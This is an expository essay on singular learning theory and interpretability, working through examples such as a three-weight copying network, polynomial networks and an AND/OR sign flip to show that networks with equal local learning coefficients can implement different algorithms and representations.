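# What weight-space posterior statistics cannot tell about a network's computation

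## What can be measured from a network's weights and from its activations

A neural network is a function built from simple layers, with a large number of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the network's predictions fit a set of examples, and then the weights stay fixed. When the trained network processes an input, each layer computes new numbers, its activations, from the numbers it receives and passes them on. Someone who wants to know how the network arrives at its answers can therefore examine its weights or its activations. They can change the weights a little and measure how much worse the predictions become, or they can run inputs through the unchanged network and record the activations of the hidden layers, which lie between input and output.

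Work on the weights draws on singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose parameters the data cannot fully determine. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient, measures how freely the weights can change without worsening the fit. Work on activations belongs to interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a trained network into parts a person can understand. Researchers study both partly to predict how networks will behave on unfamiliar inputs. Two networks can fit the same training data by different internal mechanisms and then disagree on such inputs, and, as Levine notes in *Math for AI Safety* (2026), a held-out test from the same source as the training data cannot distinguish them.

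### Four kinds of claim

Descriptions of a network often confuse its function, algorithm and representation. Suppose a network reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s is odd. The *function* is the pairing of strings with answers, which anyone can check by feeding in strings. The *algorithm* is the set of intermediate quantities the network computes and the order in which it uses them. One network might keep a single running bit and flip it at each 1, while another might compute the same function by counting the 1s and then testing whether the total is odd. The *representation* is the pattern of hidden activations that inputs produce. Two networks that both keep a running bit can store it differently, in a single neuron or spread over fifty.

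The *meaning* of an internal state is what it stands for. Suppose a direction in a hidden layer takes a high value whenever the count so far is odd. The direction may stand for that fact, but if the test strings all alternate, as in 101010, parity depends only on position, and the direction could equally track position.

The neuroscientist David Marr drew a similar division in 1982, and Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. Marr's computational level concerns the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level the representations and processes it uses, and the implementation level their physical realization. Researchers can learn a good deal at the computational level without examining the network's internals. Ku and colleagues recount that GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the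 time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in text. This finding describes the function the network computes and gives some evidence about its algorithm, but doesn't identify the algorithm.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes much of the confusion over whether different networks learn the same solution to comparisons that ignored the level of abstraction. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) rightly considers it trivial to call the hidden vectors "the representation" and the whole pass from input to output "the algorithm", because this leaves out what the vectors represent and what procedure the pass implements.

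Claims about meaning need the most care. In machine learning, "representation" usually means any pattern of hidden activity, whether or not it stands for anything. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets stricter conditions for saying that a state represents a feature of the world or of the input. The state must carry information about the feature, so that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The system must be able to use that information, and using it must enable behaviour that survives small changes in conditions. The state must also help cause the behaviour. Yetman holds that these conditions are jointly sufficient and stays neutral on whether they are necessary. The causal condition excludes information that a state carries but that plays no part in the behaviour. For example, a street map of Toronto carries information about both the streets and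 the ink in stock at the printing works, but it represents only the streets to a person crossing town, because that person acts only on the information about the streets.

### Loss, weight space and the localized posterior

The loss is the number that training reduces. For a network that outputs probabilities it is usually the average negative log-probability of the correct answers,

L(w) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w),

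where w is the full list of weights and the sum runs over n examples. Theorists distinguish this training loss from its average over the whole source of data, the population loss; the exact definitions below concern the population loss, and experiments substitute the training loss. Each complete setting of the d weights is one point in a d-dimensional weight space, and the loss gives every point a height. Training stops at some point w∗, ideally at the bottom of a valley.

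To study the valley one needs a way of wandering around in it. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, use a probability distribution over weight settings, the localized posterior:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w∗‖²).

The first term in the exponent makes weight settings with high loss improbable, and the inverse temperature β sets how strongly. The second makes settings far from w∗ improbable, and γ sets how strongly. The posterior therefore concentrates on settings that are close to the trained weights and predict nearly as well. A posterior statistic is any average or covariance over this distribution. The best known is an average of the loss. Covariances give susceptibilities, which measure how one component of the network responds when some of the data get more weight.

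### The local learning coefficient

Fix a small tolerance ε and collect all the weight settings near w∗ whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. They fill some volume V(ε), which shrinks as ε goes to zero. The local learning coefficient, or LLC, written λ, is the exponent of that shrinkage:

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The whole number m is the multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithm disappears. According to Lau and colleagues, once the error is small, halving it again takes about λ more bits of precision in specifying the weights.

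With one weight w and loss w², the values with loss at most ε form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. With d weights, each adding its own quadratic term to the loss, the volume scales as ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. If only r of the d weights affect the loss, λ falls to r/2. So in the simplest cases λ is half the number of constrained directions.

Degeneracy, the extent to which weights can move without changing the loss, can also take subtler forms. Levine works through the loss a²b² on the square where a and b run from −1 to 1. The loss is zero on both axes, and near their crossing a small movement in either direction barely raises it. The area where the loss is at most ε is 4√ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε), which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2. At ε = 0.0001 this area is about 0.22, roughly 700 times the 0.0003 for the ordinary bowl a² + b², which has λ = 1.

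In harder cases, λ and m can be found by changing coordinates. A theorem of Heisuke Hironaka guarantees a change of coordinates that turns the excess loss, locally, into a product of powers u₁^(2k₁)···u_d^(2k_d), times a positive factor that does not affect λ or m. The change stretches volume by a factor that behaves like u₁^(h₁)···u_d^(h_d). Then λ is the smallest of the ratios (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of coordinates that tie for smallest. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, illustrates this with a three-weight network whose loss is (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Substituting c = ab(bu − 1) turns the loss into a²b⁴(u² + 1) and stretches volume by |ab²|. The ratio is (1 + 1)/2 = 1 for a and (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4 for b. The remaining coordinate patches give no smaller ratio, so λ = 3/4, half of the d/2 = 3/2 expected from the number of weights.

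Finding the right substitution by hand is hard, and mathematicians have exact values of λ only for special families of models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) presents the first algorithm that always finishes for polynomials in two parameters. Networks in use have millions of weights or more, so researchers have to estimate λ by sampling.

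### Estimating λ by sampling

The estimator is short:

λ̂ = nβ · (E[L(w)] − L(w∗)),

where E is the average over the localized posterior, and β is 1/log n in the original version. A rough derivation shows why it works. If V(ε) grows as ε^λ, then the amount of weight space at excess loss ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The posterior multiplies this by e^(−nβε). The product is a gamma distribution, a standard bell-like curve with a long tail, and its mean is λ/(nβ). So one measures the mean excess loss, multiplies by nβ, and λ comes out. The sketch ignores the logarithm and the pull of γ. Lau and colleagues do not ignore the pull, but they have to conjecture, without a proof, that for suitable γ the sampled quantity converges to the λ of the volume definition.

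Drawing weights from the posterior takes most of the compute. The usual method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which amounts to gradient descent with added noise. It starts at w∗. At each step it computes the slope of the loss on a small batch of data, moves the weights slightly downhill and slightly back toward w∗, and adds a small random change to every weight. The random changes tend to raise the loss, and the downhill moves lower it. After enough steps the two balance, and the weights then visit each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. One discards the early steps, averages the loss over the later ones, and puts the average into the formula.

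The best check on estimates of the learning coefficient uses deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinearity, because a theorem gives their exact coefficients. Lau and colleagues ran chains of 10,000 to 50,000 steps on such networks, kept the last tenth of each, and closely matched the theoretical values for up to 100 million weights. Other networks have no known values to check against, and Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues point out that no theory guarantees that the sampler converges. The settings also matter. The estimate is too low if the steps are too small and too high if they are too large, and it can even be negative if the chain reaches a region of lower loss than w∗. A larger nβ keeps the sampling local and reduces bias but makes the estimate noisier, according to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), and too small an nβ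 lets the chain cross into another basin. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) applies the same estimator to transformers, the architecture behind language models, with step sizes that adapt to each weight. Tuning still depends partly on judgement. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), the main test of a sampler is to look at a plot of the loss and see whether it has settled. For networks without known values, Lau and colleagues find the estimates useful mainly for comparing models that share a context, with everything but one factor held constant.

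### Hessian, Fisher information and sharpness

Researchers measured the shape of the loss around a minimum long before they had λ. The basic tool is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each eigenvalue gives the curvature along one direction in weight space. It is large if the loss rises steeply in that direction and zero if the loss is flat to second order.

The Fisher information is a related matrix that concerns the network's predictions instead of its loss. If the weights change by a small amount δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, is about ½ δᵀI(w)δ, where I(w) is the Fisher matrix. *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) treats the Fisher matrix as a local measure of how fast predictions change with the weights. Dangel, Mucsányi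 and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, list it among the common approximations to the Hessian. Watanabe notes that the two matrices are equal at the best-fitting weights if the model can reproduce the true distribution exactly.

Sharpness summarizes all this in one number. A common choice is the largest Hessian eigenvalue, which *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) describes as the usual operational measure. Another is the sum of the eigenvalues, and a third is the worst loss anywhere in a small ball around the weights. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses for comparison, reduces that worst-case loss directly. It was designed to improve generalization (accuracy on new data), because many experiments have associated flat minima with better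 test performance.

Flatness measures have the well-known defect that they can change while the network's function stays the same. In a network of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero, one can multiply the weights going into a unit by ten and divide the weights coming out by ten without changing any output. Consider a single unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight a, both positive, and loss ½(aw − 1)². The fit is perfect whenever aw = 1, but the largest Hessian eigenvalue is 2 at a = w = 1 and about 100 at a = 0.1 and w = 10. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) corrects this by measuring flatness only after factoring out such symmetries. It proves, under several technical assumptions, that the corrected flatness limits a property of the function, namely how strongly its output reacts to small changes in the training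 inputs.

λ does not have the defect. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates stretches volumes near w∗ by a factor that stays between two positive constants, so it can alter c in the volume formula but never the exponent. In the example λ is 1/2 at both points. It also separates cases that the Hessian cannot. The losses a²b² and a²b⁴ both have a Hessian of all zeros at the origin, yet their learning coefficients there are 1/2 and 1/4. The price is that λ discards curvature. Two ordinary quadratic valleys in d dimensions, one narrow and one wide, both have λ = d/2.

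### Free energy and the choice between models

Watanabe's theory did not set out to explain what happens inside networks. Its subject was an older statistical problem, how to choose between models when a more flexible one will always fit the training data at least as well. The Bayesian answer is to compare free energies. The free energy F of a model is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the whole data set, averaged over its parameters before seeing any data. Lower is better. For large n,

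F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

where L is the loss at the best parameters and λ and m are now the values for the model as a whole, which the most degenerate of its optimal parameters set.

A model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the Fisher matrix has no zero eigenvalues. Then λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which statisticians have used since 1978. Neural networks are singular, meaning not regular, and for them BIC penalizes each parameter too heavily. An earlier attempt to account for geometry added half the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant to the BIC penalty, but as Lau and colleagues observe, a single zero eigenvalue makes that term meaningless. Watanabe showed in 2012 that a single average of the loss over a posterior at β = 1/log n can give the leading terms of F, without knowledge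 of the true distribution. The LLC estimator is a local version of that average.

The formula balances fit against degeneracy, and fit counts for more as the amount of data grows. Suppose model A has loss 0.50 and λ = 10, while model B has loss 0.45 and λ = 40. With 1,000 examples, F is about 569 for A and 726 for B, so the formula favors A, which has the lower F. With 10,000 examples it favors B, because F is then about 5,092 for A and 4,868 for B. The same arithmetic applies to two low-loss regions of one network's weight space. Levine concludes that, among solutions that fit equally well, the Bayesian posterior puts a growing share of its probability on those with the smallest λ as data increases. Networks are trained with gradient descent, however, and whether it favors the same solutions is an open question.

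A low λ does not guarantee that a network computes a simple function. Lau and colleagues show this with an invented model that has a single weight w between 0 and 1 and outputs w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The identity, at w = 1, has λ = 1/2, while the lookup table, at w = 0, has λ = 1/16, because w can move far from 0 before w⁸ becomes significant. So λ measures how precisely the weights must be set to implement a solution in a given parameterization, and here the lookup table needs less precision than the identity. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived, because a real network's weights define its internal procedure rather than blend two existing ones, but it is still a valid counterexample.

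### Tools that read the activations

A *probe* is a small model, often a linear one, that researchers train to predict a chosen property from the activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), if the probe predicts well, researchers usually conclude that the network has learned information relevant to that property. How well the probe predicts depends on the probe itself and its data set as well as on the network.

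Researchers can use a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) when they haven't chosen in advance what quantity to look for. An SAE is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. A penalty during training keeps the number of directions in each sum small. Researchers call these directions features and often find them easier to interpret than single neurons.

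A *circuit* is a set of components, together with the quantities they pass to one another, that carries out some behaviour. A proposed circuit is a claim about the algorithm, and usually also about what those quantities mean, because the description has to name what each component passes on.

*Ablation* means removing a component's output, or replacing it with something uninformative such as its average, to see how the prediction changes. Activation patching is similar, but substitutes the value the component took on a different input. Levine explains that such interventions are needed because a probe can detect a quantity that merely correlates with what the network uses.

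The estimator for λ needs the loss at a few hundred or a few thousand sampled weight settings, but its formula includes no hidden activations. The loss still depends on everything the network computes to reach its answer, so that computation could affect the geometry around w∗. The remaining question is which claims about function, algorithm, representation or meaning a number measured in weight space can support by itself.

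## Why networks with equal learning coefficients can implement different algorithms

The learning coefficient reduces the shape of the loss around a solution to a single exponent. Many different shapes have the same exponent, as a function of only two weights can show. Networks that process their inputs differently can even have the same loss shape.

### Three losses with λ = 1/2

For two weights x and y, each between −1 and 1, the losses x², x⁴ + y⁴ and x²y² are all zero at the origin. We find λ there by computing how fast the area where the loss is at most ε shrinks as ε approaches 0.

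For x², the condition is |x| ≤ √ε, and y can take any value. The region is a strip of width 2√ε and length 2, so its area is 4√ε and the exponent is 1/2.

For x⁴ + y⁴, substituting x = ε^(1/4)·s and y = ε^(1/4)·t turns the condition x⁴ + y⁴ ≤ ε into s⁴ + t⁴ ≤ 1, which describes a fixed rounded square with an area of about 3.71. The original region is this square scaled by ε^(1/4) in each direction, so its area is about 3.71√ε, and the exponent is again 1/2.

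The loss x²y² is Levine's a²b² with the variables renamed, so the region where it is below ε has area 4√ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε), with λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The logarithm comes from the parts of the region that extend along the two axes. In the quarter where both weights are positive, y can take any value when x is below √ε, which gives an area of √ε. For larger x, y must stay below √ε/x, and integrating this bound from x = √ε to 1 adds √ε · ½ log(1/ε).

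| Loss | Settings with zero loss | Area at ε = 0.0001 | λ | m | Hessian eigenvalues at the origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | a line | 0.040 | 1/2 | 1 | 2, 0 |
| x⁴ + y⁴ | one point | 0.037 | 1/2 | 1 | 0, 0 |
| x²y² | two crossing lines | 0.224 | 1/2 | 2 | 0, 0 |

The first loss has one rigid direction and one free one. The second has no free direction, but its two soft directions together restrict the area about as much as one rigid direction does. So λ = 1/2 doesn't determine how many weights affect the loss or whether any of them can move freely. The multiplicity distinguishes the third loss from the other two, and the Hessian distinguishes the first from the other two.

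Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose measuring the exponent at a chosen tolerance ε instead of in the limit ε → 0, as the slope λ(ε) = ε · d log V(ε)/dε. For x² and x⁴ + y⁴ the slope is 1/2 at every small ε. For x²y² it is 1/2 − 1/(2 + log 1/ε), about 0.41 at ε = 0.0001, so a measurement at finite tolerance could distinguish the third loss from the other two, even though all three have the same learning coefficient.

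Bushnaq and colleagues consider the one-weight loss c²w² + w⁴ with a very small c. Its learning coefficient is 1/2, but until the tolerance ε falls to about c⁴, the quartic term dominates and the slope is about 1/4, as it would be for w⁴ alone. (The paper puts the threshold at c^(1/4), but the two terms are equal at w = c, where the loss is 2c⁴.) Every sampled estimate is made at a finite tolerance, so equal estimates are weaker evidence than equal coefficients.

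### A direct route and a two-step route

Even when the learning coefficients, multiplicities and Hessian eigenvalues are all exactly equal, the algorithms can differ, as a network with three weights shows. The calculation uses only the definitions already given and does not come from a published paper.

The network receives a number x, which is now an input and not a weight. It has one hidden unit, h = bx, and its output is

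f(x) = ax + ch = (a + bc)x.

The network has a direct connection of strength a from input to output, alongside a path of strength bc through the hidden unit h. The target output is the input x itself. With inputs scaled so that E[x²] = 1, the mean squared error is K = (a + bc − 1)².

The network is perfect wherever a = 1 − bc, which defines a curved surface in the three-dimensional weight space. We can find λ on this surface by replacing the coordinate a with g = a + bc − 1. This change is smooth and invertible, and it preserves volume because its Jacobian determinant is 1. In the new coordinates K = g², so the low-loss region is a slab of thickness 2√ε around the surface. Every solution therefore has λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

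Two of them, A and B, compute the output differently. Solution A has (a, b, c) = (0, 1, 1), so it has no direct connection. Its hidden unit holds h = x, and the output is a copy of h. Solution B has (a, b, c) = (1, √2, 0), and its direct connection alone produces the output. Its hidden unit is active, with h = √2·x, but the outgoing weight is zero, so the output doesn't use it. If we count only the quantities that the output uses, A's algorithm takes two steps and B's takes one.

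Curvature, which λ discards, does not distinguish A from B. The Hessian at a solution is twice the outer product of the gradient of g with itself. That gradient is (1, c, b), so the eigenvalues are 2(1 + b² + c²), 0 and 0. The nonzero eigenvalue is 2(1 + 1 + 1) = 6 for A and 2(1 + 2 + 0) = 6 for B. The sampling estimator also returns the same value at both, ½ · 6nβ/(6nβ + γ), under a quadratic approximation.

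A probe on the hidden unit also fails to distinguish the networks, because it recovers x perfectly in both, dividing h by 1 in A and by √2 in B. Ablation does distinguish them, because setting h to zero in A makes the output zero and raises the loss from 0 to 1, while in B it changes nothing.

A path of perfect solutions connects A and B, so one could object that they are not really two algorithms. As c falls gradually from 1 to 0 and b rises from 1 to √2, with a kept equal to 1 − bc, the share of the output that travels through h, which is bc, falls smoothly from 1 to 0. The difference between A and B is therefore one of degree, but λ doesn't measure that degree, because it is 1/2 along the whole path, including the point where half of the output takes each route.

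Another reply is that the loss is too coarse. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that unless a network fits its data as well as possible, nearby weight settings with the same loss may compute different functions. Suppose a single weight θ produces the output cos θ on one input and sin θ on another, and both targets are zero. The summed squared error is 1 for every θ, so λ = 0, although the function changes with θ. Bushnaq and colleagues replace the ordinary loss with a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the outputs at a given weight setting and the outputs at the trained one. Here the behavioural loss grows like (θ − θ∗)² near the trained value θ∗, so its learning coefficient is 1/2. Although the behavioural loss separates different functions that have the same ordinary loss, it does not help distinguish A from B, because their outputs already equal the target and the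 behavioural loss is just K.

### Coefficients for parts of the network

Weight statistics can also be computed for one component at a time. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland et al., 2024) splits the weights into those of a chosen component, v, and all the others, u, and freezes u at its trained value. The refined coefficient is the ordinary λ of the smaller problem in which only v can vary. The loss can be computed on any chosen data.

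The natural part of the copying network to examine is the path through h, with weights b and c. In A, freezing a at 0 leaves the loss (bc − 1)². Near b = c = 1, bc changes at a steady rate as the weights move off the curve bc = 1, so the loss constrains one direction and the refined coefficient is 1/2. In B, freezing a at 1 leaves the loss b²c², which is approximately 2c² near b = √2 and c = 0, so the coefficient is again 1/2. The two networks therefore have the same refined coefficient even when it is computed for the right path.

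Freezing c as well does separate A from B, in agreement with the ablation. In A, the loss as a function of b alone is (b − 1)², so the learning coefficient is 1/2. In B, c is zero, so the loss is zero for every b. The volume of low-loss parameters therefore does not shrink as the loss threshold falls, and the coefficient is 0.

A third solution shows that the agreement is partly coincidental. Solution C has (a, b, c) = (1, 0, √2), so the hidden unit outputs zero but its outgoing weight is large.

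| Solution (a, b, c) | λ of all weights | λ of {b, c} | λ of {b} | λ of {c} | Loss after setting h to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0, 1, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| B (1, √2, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| C (1, 0, √2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

In C, the coefficient of {b} is 1/2 because any change in b would reach the output, but ablating h does nothing because h is already zero. The coefficient of {b} is positive when the output uses h, and the coefficient of {c} is positive when h is active. Ablation has an effect only when both conditions hold, so in this network the two refined coefficients together predict its result. However, computing them requires knowing beforehand which weights lead into h and which lead out.

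Even this rule can fail when the hidden unit is nonlinear. Suppose every input is positive, the unit's activation cannot exceed 1, and b is so large that every input drives the activation to that limit. Small changes in b then have no effect, so the coefficient of {b} is 0. Ablating the unit may still ruin the output, because it makes a large change in the activation, and the refined coefficient measures only the effect of small changes in weights.

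Wang and colleagues found a similar case in a two-layer transformer trained on text. Two of its attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) were induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred earlier. At the end of training, their refined coefficients on the training mixture were nearly identical. When Wang and colleagues recomputed the coefficients on computer code, one head's was clearly higher. They then ablated each head and looked at which predictions worsened most. The head with the higher coefficient on code mattered more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. Changing the data had therefore exposed a somewhat different role that the coefficients on the training mixture did not show. No change of inputs could expose the difference between A and B in this way, because it would only multiply K by a different E[x²].

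### What unequal coefficients establish

Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates don't change λ, so two solutions with different coefficients must differ in their local geometry. But equal coefficients don't imply the same geometry or the same algorithm. The three losses at the start have equal coefficients but different geometry, and A and B implement different algorithms even though their local geometry is the same.

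Different algorithms may have different geometry. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, show that Turing machines that compute the same function can differ in this way, and *Patterning* (2026) uses the learning coefficient λ to determine which of several equally accurate algorithms the Bayesian posterior favours. Both papers concern cases in which the coefficients differ, and they give no reason to expect that different algorithms always have different coefficients.

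Solutions can also differ in geometry without a meaningful difference in algorithm. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, considers a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output that computes b(ax)^r for a whole number r ≥ 2. If the target is zero, the loss is proportional to b²a^(2r), and the network can reach zero loss in two ways. If a = 0 and b is not zero, the loss near the solution behaves like a^(2r), so the learning coefficient λ is 1/(2r). If b = 0 and a is not zero, the loss behaves like b², so λ = 1/2. In both cases the network outputs zero because one weight is zero. For r = 2, the coefficients are 1/4 and 1/2, and they differ by a factor of two because the activation function squares a but not b.

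These gaps are less surprising given that the available formulas for λ contain only ranks, numbers of weights and orders of vanishing. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) bounds λ using the rank of the Fisher matrix, the number of weights attached to redundant hidden units, and the lowest powers at which those weights enter the loss. Consider a network with one input, one output and two hidden units with a smooth activation such as swish, and a target that needs only one unit. If the spare unit's two weights are both zero, the formula gives λ = 3/2, whereas a regular model with the same number of weights has λ = d/2 = 2. The useful unit's two weights contribute 1/2 each. The spare unit contributes another 1/2 because its part of the loss has the form a²b², which is zero on the same pair of crossing lines as before. The calculation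 depends on what the useful unit computes only through a condition that its effects be independent of the spare unit's.

According to *From Global to Local* (2025), the learning coefficient λ at any solution of a deep linear network depends only on the solution's rank pattern, which lists the ranks of the weight matrices and of their products. Solutions with the same rank pattern therefore have the same λ.

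### Two separate solutions in a polynomial network

The copying network is limited as evidence because its solutions blend into one another and it is linear. Work on polynomial networks, whose units raise their input to a fixed power, provides an example with neither limitation.

The example comes from Graziani (2026), in *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks*. The network has two inputs, x and y, two hidden layers of two squaring units each, and two outputs. It has twelve weights and no biases. The function to compute is the pair

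(x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)².

Two weight settings compute the same outputs, (x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)², in different ways. The first squares x and y, adds and subtracts the squares, and squares both results. The second squares x + y and x − y, then takes half the sum and half the difference of those squares, which gives x² + y² and 2xy. It squares both of these, outputs (x² + y²)², and subtracts (2xy)² from it to get the other output, (x² − y²)².

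The two networks agree on every input but compute different intermediate quantities. For the inputs 3 and 1, the first network computes 9 and 1, then 10 and 8, then 100 and 64. The second computes 4 and 2, squares them to get 16 and 4, combines these into 10 and 6, squares again to get 100 and 36, and outputs 100 and 100 − 36 = 64.

Some changes to the weights merely relabel the network, such as swapping two units in a layer, or multiplying a unit's incoming weights by t and dividing its outgoing weights by t². Graziani shows that no combination of these operations turns one setting into the other. Apart from such relabelling, exactly three settings compute this function, and the third needs complex numbers. A network with real weights therefore has only two ways to compute it, which, unlike A and B, are not connected by a path of perfect solutions.

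Both networks have the same learning coefficient, λ. The twelve weights allow four independent rescalings, one for each hidden unit, which leaves d = 8 dimensions. In the later note, Graziani obtains λ = d/2 = 4, with multiplicity m = 1.

This value was unexpected given earlier results about the set of functions the network can compute. That set is a curved surface in a space of polynomials, and it is not smooth at some points, called singular points. In every architecture for which mathematicians had located all the singular points, those points were functions that a smaller network of the same kind could compute. λ should be lower at these functions, because the superfluous units leave weights free to vary.

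Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks*, support part of this picture with a theorem about the Jacobian, the matrix of first-order changes in the function as the weights move. For activation functions z^r with r > 9(D(D − 1))^(L−1), where D is the largest width and L the number of weight matrices, the Jacobian's rank falls below the maximum exactly where some hidden unit is inactive or redundant. They add that λ is half this rank whenever a quadratic approximation to the loss is exact. For a network the size of Graziani's, the theorem requires r > 36, so it does not cover the example's squaring units, where r = 2.

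The function in the example is also a singular point, though every unit is active and none is redundant. Graziani calls such points exceptional and proves that they arise in only three ways. Separate weight settings may compute the same function, so two sheets of the surface cross (a node). The Jacobian may lose rank at some weight setting (a cusp). Or functions close to the given one may require weights that tend to infinity.

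The note's main theorem covers the first and third, provided that the second is absent. Suppose that no redundant network computes the function, even as a limit, and that some weight setting inside the allowed region computes it. Suppose also that the Jacobian has full rank d at every real setting in the region that computes the function. Then λ = d/2 and m = 1, the same values as at a typical smooth point. At a cusp, λ does drop as expected. If the rank at some setting inside the region is r < d, then λ is at most (d + r)/4, which is 3.75 for d = 8 and r = 7. Graziani has therefore shown only that λ does not distinguish typical points from exceptional points where the Jacobian has full rank at each weight setting. The theorem assumes a bounded region of weights and Gaussian noise on the outputs, and does not cover ReLU networks or transformers.

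The learning coefficient λ depends on the neighbourhood of one weight setting at a time, so it does not capture relations between two settings. Similarly, a point travelling along a figure of eight passes the crossing twice, moving smoothly each time, and you cannot tell from a record of either passage alone that the path crosses itself.

The same construction works in larger networks. Graziani checked nineteen architectures with exact arithmetic, up to a network with seven units in every layer. In each, the Jacobian has full rank at both real settings, so both have λ = d/2 by the local step in the theorem's proof. Subtracting 14 rescalings from the widest network's 147 weights gives d = 133, so the coefficient is 66.5 at both settings. The coefficient of the model as a whole remains unproved for the larger networks, since other real weight settings might compute the same function and have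 a lower coefficient.

It is less clear how common such pairs are. This construction depends on squaring and fails for higher powers, by a polynomial version of Fermat's last theorem, and Graziani conjectures that exceptional points disappear once the powers are high enough. Kohn and colleagues restate an earlier result that, for large powers, the function determines the weights up to relabelling unless some unit is inactive or redundant. In these networks, two solutions without such units could not compute the same function by different algorithms, whatever their learning coefficients. Neither result applies to the networks in practical use, so the polynomial example proves that networks with equal coefficients can implement different algorithms but does not show how often they do.

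The two polynomial solutions do differ in a way that a study of the weights could detect. Small weight changes can alter the function in eight independent ways at each solution, but not in the same eight. At the second solution, but not the first, a small weight change can add a small multiple of x³y + xy³ to the second output while leaving the first output unchanged to first order. A statistic that recorded how predictions on individual inputs respond to weight changes could therefore, in principle, distinguish these two networks, even though λ cannot. It would not distinguish A from B, because every weight change in the copying network alters the function by a multiple of x.

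## Why the shape of the loss does not fix what a hidden layer represents

Networks can compute their answers in different ways and still share every local feature of the loss, as the direct and two-step solutions of the copying network showed. The hidden unit carried the same information in both solutions, the input x. But the information in a hidden layer and what a unit represents can also differ while the loss keeps exactly the same shape.

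### Turning AND into OR by flipping signs

Consider a network with two inputs, each +1 for true or −1 for false, and suppose that all four combinations are equally likely. The network has one hidden layer and computes

f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where σ is the activation function. A positive output means true and a negative one means false. With labels y = ±1, the logistic loss is the average of log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), which is small when f(x) is large and has the same sign as y.

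AND is true only if both inputs are true, and OR is false only if both are false. Negating both inputs, applying AND and negating the answer therefore gives OR, so OR(x) = −AND(−x). A network for AND becomes one for OR in the same way. If we flip the signs of W₁, W₂ and b₂ but keep b₁, the output becomes −W₂σ(−W₁x + b₁) − b₂, which is −f(−x). The loss depends only on the product of label and output, where the two new minus signs cancel. The flipped network's loss on OR at the input x therefore equals the original network's loss on AND at −x, and the averages over all four inputs are equal. (This argument needs only the definitions above and does not come from a published paper.)

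The equality holds at every weight setting. Flipping signs reflects weight space, so it also preserves distances and volumes. The loss around an AND network is therefore the mirror image of the loss around the corresponding OR network. The two networks have the same λ, multiplicity and Hessian eigenvalues, and their localized posteriors are reflections of each other. The logistic loss has no minimum here, because scaling up the weights of a correct network always lowers it. Adding a penalty on the squared weights creates a minimum, and the argument still holds because the flip doesn't change the penalty.

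For example, an AND network with a single hidden ReLU unit computes h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and outputs 2h − 1. Flipping the signs of its input weights, output weight and output bias gives h = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ − 1) and the output 1 − 2h.

| Inputs | Hidden unit, AND network | Output | Hidden unit, OR network | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, false | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| false, true | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
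| true, false | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| true, true | 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

The loss is about 0.313 on every input in both networks. In the AND network an active hidden unit means that both inputs are true, and in the OR network it means that both are false.

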